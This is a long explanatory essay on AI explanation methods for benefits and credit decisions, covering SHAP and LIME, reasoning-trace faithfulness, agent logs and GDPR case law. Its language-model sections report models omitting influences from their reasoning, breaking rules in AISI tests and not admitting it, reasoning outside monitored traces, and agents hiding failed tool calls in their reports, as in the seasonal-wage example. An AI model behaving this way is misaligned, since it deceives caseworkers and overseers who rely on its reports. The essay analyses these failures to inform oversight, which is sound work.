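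Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless, since two methods can correctly answer different questions. But an operator normally sees only one list of reasons and doesn't know which question it answers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more, but two methods can also agree on a misleading reason.

Even a single method can produce different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and cases, each time drawing a new sample of 100 comparison cases, a sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials. For one type of neural network trained on a large consumer credit dataset, two runs produced different top factors 42.9% of the time. In another example, the model refused a loan with high confidence. The main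 reasons in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, but in another they were savings, the checking account and credit history. An applicant might respond to the first list by asking for a smaller loan and to the second by starting to save.

The explanations were much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the same type of network kept its top factor in about 96 to 97% of runs. A buyer can therefore only tell whether SHAP is stable on its own system by rerunning it there. In the credit experiment, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. Five runs would be practical for a disputed refusal, but probably too slow for every file in a queue.

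### What a high score does not tell an applicant

A positive SHAP score compares an applicant with the average applicant, though people may naturally read it as advice. Suppose a model estimates the chance of loan approval from income alone, and the average applicant has a 40% chance while a particular applicant has 60%. SHAP scores must add up to the difference, so her income gets +20 points. The score would be the same whether her chance rose or fell with another $100 a month, so it doesn't show that earning more would help.

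*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score must depend only on that input's contribution. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

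The proof shows that a flexible enough family of possible models contains one for every combination of an input's score and the model's behaviour near the applicant's case, such as an output that rises or falls with income. This is possible because the model's behaviour far from her case, where the baseline lies, can be chosen to produce the score. Someone who knows only the score therefore can't tell whether the output rises or falls near her case. More precisely, for any rule that uses the score to distinguish the two behaviours, the worst-case chance of recognising one plus the worst-case chance of recognising the other is at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

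This result covers the worst case. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose scores do reveal their behaviour, and scores might be more reliable for the models people actually train than for the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on data in tables, but were no better than guessing on images.

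*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated. It also proves that scoring groups of inputs together can work where separate scores cannot.

The theorem supports the EU model clauses' choice to ask for counterfactuals as well as main factors, because a supplier can't reliably work out the counterfactuals from the scores and has to change the input and run the model again. One run is enough to find out whether an applicant would have qualified with wages $200 lower. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detection. Software can do that overnight, but a caseworker can't do it by hand.

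### Can an explanation expose a hidden flaw?

The best evidence for LIME comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model's accuracy was only 57.3% on newly collected web pages. The ordinary accuracy test had not revealed the problem because the test posts shared the same quirk.

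The researchers also deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

A model's reliance on snow is easy to recognise once an explanation highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help when nobody knows which flaw to look for. They trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed the flaw by adding the cue to other images and checking that the prediction changed. They also had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rate whether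 they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of the participants had heard about the possible cues.

Without a warning, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the flaw. With a warning, only one did, and only when the cue was visible. That method tests the model for a concept the user names in advance. In separate tests, feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the failure is and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. That would help an engineer comparing models, but a buyer's staff are in a position closer to that of the participants in the 200-person study.

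For a benefits office, the equivalent might be a tool that has learned to treat poorly scanned forms as suspicious. A caseworker who already suspected this could look for it in the explanations, but one who didn't would probably see scattered highlights on a form and ignore them.

Some explanations hardly depend on the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for methods that highlight parts of an image. The check replaces what the model has learned with random numbers to see whether the highlights change. For some methods, they barely did. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with SHAP. They trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, where it was 96% accurate, and another of the same type on the same data with random labels. The explanations of the two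 classifiers were hard to tell apart.

A supplier could also mislead a buyer on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP return harmless-looking reasons. Both methods rely partly on the model's answers to artificial cases, which may differ from how it treats real people. A reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence of fairness, although this doesn't mean that suppliers deceive buyers in this way.

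### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

One test compares an explanation with the model's true reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with models simple enough to read, which used at most ten words per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. The result is encouraging, but buyers need explanations for models they can't read, and nobody has a list of those models' true reasons. Krishna and colleagues describe another test, which removes the supposedly important inputs, retrains the model and measures the change. Buyers seldom have the access needed to do this.

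Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's output, only different ways of summarising the model's behaviour. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model, but they can't show that one of two reasonable summaries is the correct one.

This seems right about scores, as the household example shows, but people can still check many other claims about a model. They can find out whether "the model would not have flagged this household if its wages had been $200 lower" is true by running the model with the lower wages. They can also check whether "the model ignores the postcode", although confirming that takes many runs. A buyer who asks for claims of this kind can test them without first deciding what a model's true reasons are.

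Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness but can't substitute for it. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that condenses the comparison data into a few typical cases. Its results varied much less from run to run, but on the large credit dataset, the top three features in 78 to 90% of its explanations differed from those in the full-data version by more than the researchers' threshold. A supplier could therefore use this version to show that its explanations are the same every time, while showing very little about whether they are good.

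### When the supplier chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal transparency when the parties are in conflict. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The party that provides the explanation and the party that relies on it have opposing interests.
2. Many different explanations of the same decision are defensible.
3. The recipient can't tell whether the provider has picked a convenient one.
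4. Anyone with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly instead.

The conflict of interest is clearest when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to challenge the refusal. The bank has no reason to choose an explanation that helps her case. Bordt and colleagues write about this kind of dispute and assume that a system's developer and the organisation using it usually want the same thing, so their argument does not automatically extend to a supplier and a deployer. Both want a system that works, and a supplier hoping to renew its contract has some reason to help find errors. But their interests conflict when an error would mean a refund, a suspension or a discrimination claim. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini's review of the legal debate, adds that companies have strong incentives to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. These incentives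 can matter even if nobody acts in bad faith, because engineers may keep the settings that looked most sensible in the sales demonstration.

Several explanations can be defensible, and the supplier chooses the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model that performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even where their predictions matched. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. All of these counterfactuals are true of the model, whereas the supplier's choices affect what the numbers mean when an explanation uses scores.

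The contract determines whether the recipient can detect a convenient choice by the supplier. A caseworker who sees one list can't tell what another method would have produced. If the buyer fixed the method, its settings and the comparison data before any dispute arose, the supplier couldn't choose them case by case. The supplier could still propose favourable settings at the outset, or choose, among equally accurate models, the one with the most presentable explanations.

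Direct testing makes explanations mostly redundant for auditors. An auditor can find out whether a system treats two groups differently by comparing its results for each, as DWP did. The supplier's explanations add little to that comparison, and Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to ignore them. But an explanation can suggest a test that nobody had thought of. The model that sorted posts about religion passed its accuracy test and failed only on new data, and LIME revealed why. A caseworker with a queue of files also cannot audit the model each time she doubts an output, so direct testing does not replace explanations for her.

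The argument is therefore strong for disputes with affected people and weaker for the routine work a supplier and a deployer do together to fix a system. A single contract usually has to cover both, and an explanation used in good faith for debugging may later be used as evidence against an applicant.

### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining unreadable models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. A separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the explanation is a simple stand-in that matches the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the office doesn't know which cases those are. Even Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, write that "the best explanation of a simple model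 is the model itself".

A readable model also removes much of the supplier's discretion over how to explain it. With a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, the screen can show the actual calculation. The supplier still chooses the model but can't choose a flattering description of it afterwards. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate for this reason, but they knew of no research testing this when the parties were in conflict.

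Nannini describes the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, as debated. Rudin disputes it for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or months in a job. Bordt and colleagues' comparisons give Rudin some support, since a simple linear model performed about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on both their diabetes and breast cancer data. Those datasets are small and tidy, and a benefits agency's records may be neither. Without settling the general question, the agency can ask bidders to train both kinds of model and compare them on its own closed cases. If the complex model gets 100 more cases right in every 10,000, the agency can decide whether that is worth losing a calculation its staff can follow.

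Images and text are a more serious difficulty. One pixel means nothing alone, and nobody has a short, readable formula for recognising a melanoma or understanding a claimant's letter. Refusing unreadable models for such input would often mean refusing automation. Sometimes an office can divide the task. A complex model could read the wage from a scanned payslip, and a simple published rule could compare it with the income limit. The caseworker could then check the wage against the payslip and the rule against the policy, without knowing how the model recognises digits. This works less well when the whole task is a judgment about text. Offices increasingly use language models for such tasks, and these models can also write their own reasons.

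Engineers would also lose a useful tool if they gave up attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no training in machine learning to look at LIME's explanations of the religion model and mark words it should not use. After three rounds, the retrained models did much better on new web pages. The rounds took each sequence of participants about 11 minutes in total. This worked because everyone wanted a better model and could change it, and because fresh data showed whether the changes had helped. A caseworker deciding one claim has none of these advantages.

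A weighted sum of 15 inputs is easy to follow, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction based on hundreds of inputs, even if every weight is visible. A buyer that wants a readable model therefore also has to limit its size. A readable model shows what caused its output, but participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still missed their model's large errors even though they could see exactly how it worked.

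## Can a language model's stated reasons be relied on?

A language model can write reasons for its answer, so a supplier does not need a separate method such as LIME or SHAP to produce an explanation. These reasons are much easier to read than a list of scores. But the model produces them by the same process as the rest of its text, which does not guarantee that they describe what caused the answer. Since 2023, experiments have repeatedly found factors that influenced a model's answer but did not appear in its stated reasons.

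### Trace, summary, rationale and log

A supplier could deliver any of four different records and call it an explanation.

| Record | What produces it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The model, before it answers | Wrong figures, mistaken assumptions and doubts missing from the final answer | Influences that the model did not write down |
| Summary of the trace | Often a second model | The main line of argument, in a form people have time to read | Whatever the trace lacked, plus whatever the summary dropped |
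| Rationale | The model, after it has answered | That someone can make a case for the answer | Whether that case played any part in producing the answer |
| Log of actions and sources | The software around the model | Which searches ran, which documents opened and what failed | Why the model took those steps, or how it used what it found |

The raw trace, which researchers call the chain of thought, has one advantage over a rationale written after the answer. The model writes the trace first, and each new word depends on the words before it, so the trace can affect the answer.

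Buyers will seldom receive the raw trace, though. Developers worry about distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training its own model on the output, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of part of the analysis in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. An integrator that licenses such a model can hardly promise a benefits office more access than AISI had.

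Most buyers will therefore get a summary, which can omit information that the trace contained. If traces mention a decisive influence in 50% of cases, and summaries keep 80% of those mentions, the reader learns of the influence in only 40% of cases. The experiments on traces described below used the full text, so their results are probably the best a buyer of summaries could expect.

### How researchers test stated reasons

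One way to test a model's stated reasons is to ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the stated reasons mention the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models mention hints that influence their answers. In one version, they gave the model sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, and the models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the hint.

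A caseworker could easily give an AI assistant a hint by accident. Suppose she asks it to check a household's income and adds that she thinks the income is over the limit. The assistant agrees and cites the wages on the application. If her remark influenced the answer, the assistant has repeated her own opinion to her, but its stated reasons make the answer look like an independent check.

Another test changes the trace itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably did not need the trace to reach it. The results varied widely between tasks. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning, perhaps because they can more often solve a problem without writing anything down.

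Neither test can show that a trace is complete. A hint test covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant. If researchers insert a mistake into the trace and the answer doesn't change, the model may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake.

Both of these papers studied models that wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers later began training "reasoning models" to write long traces before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested whether these traces were more faithful, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The traces that left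 out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

These percentages include a correction for chance, because a model may change its answer when asked the same question again. Suppose researchers add a hint to each of 1,000 questions with four options. The model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the other two options 40 times. The hints can't explain those 40 switches, which suggest that chance sends about 20 answers to any one option. The hints therefore caused roughly 180 of the 200 switches. If 45 of the traces mention the hint, the corrected rate is 45/180, or 25%.

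Anthropic also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six setups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The 25% figure covers only multiple-choice questions where the model used a hint that researchers had planted, so a buyer can't take it as the share of all traces that are honest. Using such a hint takes no reasoning. On a task that requires twenty dependent steps, a model has less room to take a shortcut without writing it down.

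### What has changed with current models

Both models in the Anthropic study are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes newer tests of the same type. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the trace and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer.

OpenAI scores the result with a measure called g-mean². In its basic form, this is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that calls every answer influenced scores zero because it clears none.

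Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra, a 2026 model, than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. But length did not explain everything. In a test on health queries involving the patient's opinion, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave reasons that looked independent of the change, leaving a reader with the same problem as the caseworker.

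In the same health test, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did. OpenAI counts this as a clear improvement in faithfulness. It may matter more to operators than the decline in the traces, since they usually see only the final answer. A buyer who wants to know how well a product discloses its reasons therefore has to test the text operators see, rather than rely on a developer's score for raw traces.

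Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without any written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with an estimated six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

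OpenAI does not currently plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, so buyers won't encounter these exact conditions. The result still affects how much a trace can prove. If a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, it can probably also decide whether a household's wages exceed a limit, then write a few tidy lines that had little to do with the decision. Competition mathematics and benefits rules are difficult in different ways, so this inference would need testing.

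The trend seems to come from ordinary progress in model development. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looked at two warning signs, a model's ability to reason without a trace and its ability to control what the trace contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without a trace, and some design changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues call both signs imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

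Findings also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra had significantly more such control than earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected. A supplier's test of one model version is therefore poor evidence about the next, and a buyer would need to repeat it when the model changes.

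### Asking the model afterwards

A buyer who tries to fill the gaps in a trace by asking the model what it did may get an inaccurate answer. In its study of cheating, AISI gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack and how. Every model broke the rules some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so this isn't necessarily deception, but a supervisor would be misinformed either way.

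The traces often did not help. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses how much to write before each action and rarely wrote anything before the actions that broke the rules. AISI still found many of the violations by having another model review the full sequence of reasoning and actions, and staff also checked transcripts by hand. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the automated review may have missed some violations.

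These were security exercises with unusual incentives to misbehave, so the rates would not carry over to an office assistant. The result does show that when a model is the only source of information about what it did, a second statement from it adds little evidence to the first.

### What traces can still reveal

Traces can still be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors who could read the trace detected more than those who saw only the model's actions, and that longer traces were typically more revealing. The Astra tests found the same. *Monitoring Monitorability* also argues that researchers have set the wrong standard, because most practical purposes do not require full faithfulness. It proposes asking instead whether a reader can detect a particular thing about what the model did.

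This argument works well for many ordinary mistakes. Suppose an assistant's trace includes the line "the limit for a household of three is $2,100", and the correct limit is $2,300. The caseworker has found something to check, even if the trace is incomplete or that line did not cause the answer. But a trace with no visible mistake does not show that the answer is sound.

Guan and colleagues found, across many kinds of test, that a monitor could detect more as models wrote longer traces. Anthropic's unfaithful traces were longer than its faithful ones, but that comparison only covered whether a trace mentioned one planted hint. Both findings can hold because a model can write at length without mentioning a hint, but when a task requires more steps than it can manage unaided, it has to write down the intermediate results, and a reader can then find the step that went wrong.

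Reasoning traces should be most useful for long calculations and investigations, and least useful for quick judgments. As models improve, they will handle more tasks as quick judgments. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using traces alongside other safety methods, since some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and changes in training could make the traces less informative.

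The conditions in this research also differ from those in a benefits office. The readers in OpenAI's tests were AI models that could examine every line, and many of the tests concerned deliberate misconduct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists ordinary mistakes among the things monitoring should detect. However, a caseworker with forty files won't read thousands of words about each. If she reads only the parts that sound like an argument, the trace may persuade her in the same way as the written explanations that misled medical students.

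A log avoids part of this problem because other records can confirm it, while no such record exists for a motive. If a log shows that an assistant opened a payslip at 10:02, the document system should have a matching entry.

### Agents and their plans

Logs matter more for agents, which are systems that take their own actions. An agent often starts by showing the user a plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a paper on why oversight of agents tends to fail, describes work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

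An agent writes its plan before it acts, so the plan can't show that a tool failed or that the agent skipped a step. Someone who approves a sensible plan has checked, at most, what the agent intended to do. It is understandable that people review the plan instead of the record of the agent's actions, because a plan takes a minute to read, while the record may run to hundreds of entries that appear faster than anyone can review them.

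An agent's final report can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools or produced reports that concealed failures. One of these studies found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made false claims about tools more common.

OpenAI tested a simple version of this with Astra. It gave the model tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the model disclosed this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra did. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, such as false claims to have completed an action, Sol produced them four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour.

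Newer models can evidently get much better at disclosing their failures, which counts against assuming that every agent hides them. But a tenfold improvement only compares two models, and a buyer needs to know how often the product it is buying omits failures on the buyer's own tasks and with its own tools. Even a rare omission matters if nothing on the operator's screen reveals it.

### A failed search that the summary leaves out

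Suppose a farm worker applies for food assistance, which has an income limit of $2,000 a month. The worker earned $18,000 in six months of the year and nothing in the other six. The agency's policy manual tells staff to average seasonal wages over the months worked, which gives $3,000 a month, so the worker would be refused. But in May the agency issued a memo telling staff to average seasonal wages over the whole year, which gives $1,500 a month, so the worker qualifies.

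The caseworker asks a research agent which rule applies. The agent plans to search the manual and this year's memos, then compare the two. Afterwards it gives her this summary: "Checked the manual and this year's memos. The manual averages seasonal wages over the months worked. Found no memo changing this." The agent recommends refusal.

The software that runs the agent's tools has kept a log:

| Time | Action | Result |
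|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Search manual for "seasonal wages" | 3 pages found |
| 10:02:15 | Open manual page on seasonal wages | Opened |
| 10:02:21 | Search 2026 memos for "seasonal wages" | Error: no response |
| 10:02:51 | Repeat memo search | Error: no response |
| 10:03:04 | Write answer | Sent to caseworker |

The agent found no memo because the search never worked. The last sentence of its summary is literally true, which makes the summary more misleading than an obvious mistake would be. The plan makes this worse, because a caseworker who remembers that the agent intended to search the memos will assume it did.

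A list of sources would not help the caseworker much. It would contain one link, to a real page in the manual that supports the agent's statement, and she would have to notice that a memo was missing. If a contract required only retrieval sources, one of the items in GSA's final clause, she might get no more than such a list.

If she asked the agent to justify its answer, it could cite the manual again. The raw trace might show the gap if the agent had written that the memo database was not responding and that the manual would probably be enough. But the agent might not have written this down, and even if it had, the supplier might not be able to show her the trace.

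The log settles the question, provided that the software writes it and it records failed actions as well as successful ones. If the model wrote the log, it could repeat the same omission there. The log must also distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that did not run. The agency can then compare the entries with the memo database's own records.

She is unlikely to open a log for every file, but the software could use the log to show "memo search failed" beside the recommendation. She would then know to look for the memo herself, even if the model didn't mention the failure.

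The log would help less if the search had worked but the memo had used the phrase "irregular farm income". It would show a successful search with no results, and only someone who knew the agency's vocabulary would see that the agent had searched for the wrong words.

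## What does the law count as a meaningful explanation?

European data protection law and American credit law both entitle people to some account of why an organisation decided against them. Lawmakers wrote these rules so that the affected person can understand a refusal and challenge it. The duty to explain usually falls on the deployer, which may need the supplier's help to meet it, and this is one reason explainability clauses exist.

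The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a loan, this is normally the bank. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

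Articles 13 to 15 cover what the organisation must tell her. Article 13 applies when it collects data from her directly, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks. All three require it to tell her that it makes such automated decisions and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for her.

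None of these articles mentions a right to have a particular decision explained. That right appears only in Recital 71 of the regulation's preamble, which lists the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create binding rights by themselves.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argues that the GDPR entitles people only to a general account of how a system works. On this reading, a credit scoring company must tell an applicant in advance what kinds of data it uses and how a score affects interest rates. It does not have to tell her, after scoring her, which of her own data it considered or how much weight each item received.

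Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied later that year. The two papers disagree at four points.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention a right to an explanation, and scholars disagree about what the omission means. Wachter and colleagues think it was deliberate, since the European Parliament proposed a binding right in 2013 and the final text mentions one only in a recital. Selbst and Powles agree that Article 22 does not create the right by itself, but they find it in Articles 13 to 15. They consider the drafting history inconclusive, since negotiators may have dropped the phrase because other articles already covered it.

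The papers also disagree about timing. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to inform people around the time it obtains their data, and Wachter and colleagues point out that nobody can give the reasons for a decision before it is made. Selbst and Powles answer that most models are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so a complete explanation of the system, combined with the applicant's data, would reveal her result.

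This reply works for a published points table, but a company could describe its system in much less detail. An applicant who knows only that a bank considers "income and existing debts" can't work out her own result. Selbst and Powles respond that such a description would not be meaningful. Their case therefore depends more on the word "meaningful" than on determinism. This helps their case, because language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

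Article 15 is harder to square with the narrow reading, since a person can use it after the decision. Wachter and colleagues argue that it should mean the same thing as Articles 13 and 14 because the wording matches, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They admit that the wording alone does not settle the question. Selbst and Powles object that only timing limits what Articles 13 and 14 can require, and that Article 15 has no such limit.

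Finally, Wachter and colleagues cite the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved". Most member states had interpreted this as covering a system's general workings, and trade secrets limited the right further. Selbst and Powles reply that the GDPR replaced the directive and added the word "meaningful", and that the detailed evidence comes only from Germany and Austria.

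Selbst and Powles propose that information is meaningful if the person can use it, at minimum to exercise her legal rights. A refused applicant, for example, should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They oppose a fixed rule about what an explanation must contain, even one requiring the main factors, because it might prohibit useful models that a company could explain in another way.

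### Would such a right help?

Edwards and Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* focuses more on whether people would benefit from the right to an explanation than on whether the right exists. They note that it covers only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects, and that people may not know when a system has made a decision about them. The explanations that computer scientists can produce may also fall short of what the law calls meaningful information, especially when a model uses many inputs.

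Edwards and Veale's most important objection is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. A British benefits model, for example, wrongly flagged some age groups more often than others. A claimant could have received an accurate explanation of her own case without learning that other people her age had the same problem. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that gives them no real remedy. They would put more effort into building better systems and letting regulators and civil society groups examine whole systems.

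This is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, but a less persuasive one against having them, because outside reviewers of a whole system may never look at one applicant's file. If the file contains someone else's debt, the applicant is probably the person best placed to notice.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that describing a model's rules does not justify them. They call a model inscrutable when people can't understand its rules, and nonintuitive when people understand the rules but can't see why those rules make sense. A better description can fix the first problem but not the second.

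They give the example of a real credit scoring system from the 1970s or thereabouts, which awarded points for time at the applicant's current address:

| Time at current address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again |

Anyone can read these rules, but it is hard to say why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who has stayed for three years. The pattern might be real or an accident of the data. An applicant who received the table would know exactly how she lost 12 points, but not whether the deduction was justified.

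Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge a rule by intuition once they can see it. Intuition exposes obviously bad rules, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed. For those patterns, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how the developers built the model, including which alternatives they rejected and why. All this would hardly fit in a refusal letter, but a supplier could record it in the system's general documentation.

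### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since settled much of the 2017 dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already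 complied. CK went to court again.

The Viennese court appointed an expert, who said CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

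The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which data the system used and how. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

This largely supports Selbst and Powles. The court found the right in Article 15, used Recital 71 to interpret it, and judged an explanation by whether it lets the person express her view and contest the decision. But it did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

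That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which a supplier can check by rerunning the model. A supplier that described SHAP scores as the principles "actually applied" would claim more than SHAP can show.

A formula can still help experts verify a decision. In draft guidance quoted by Selbst and Powles, Europe's data protection authorities said that organisations should also provide the mathematical details where experts need them for this. CK's case shows why verification matters. The firm's information suggested that she had good credit, but its actual assessment led to a refusal. The CJEU said that if the Austrian court confirmed this discrepancy, the firm would have to explain it. CK could also use her right of access to obtain the actual credit profile and check her personal data.

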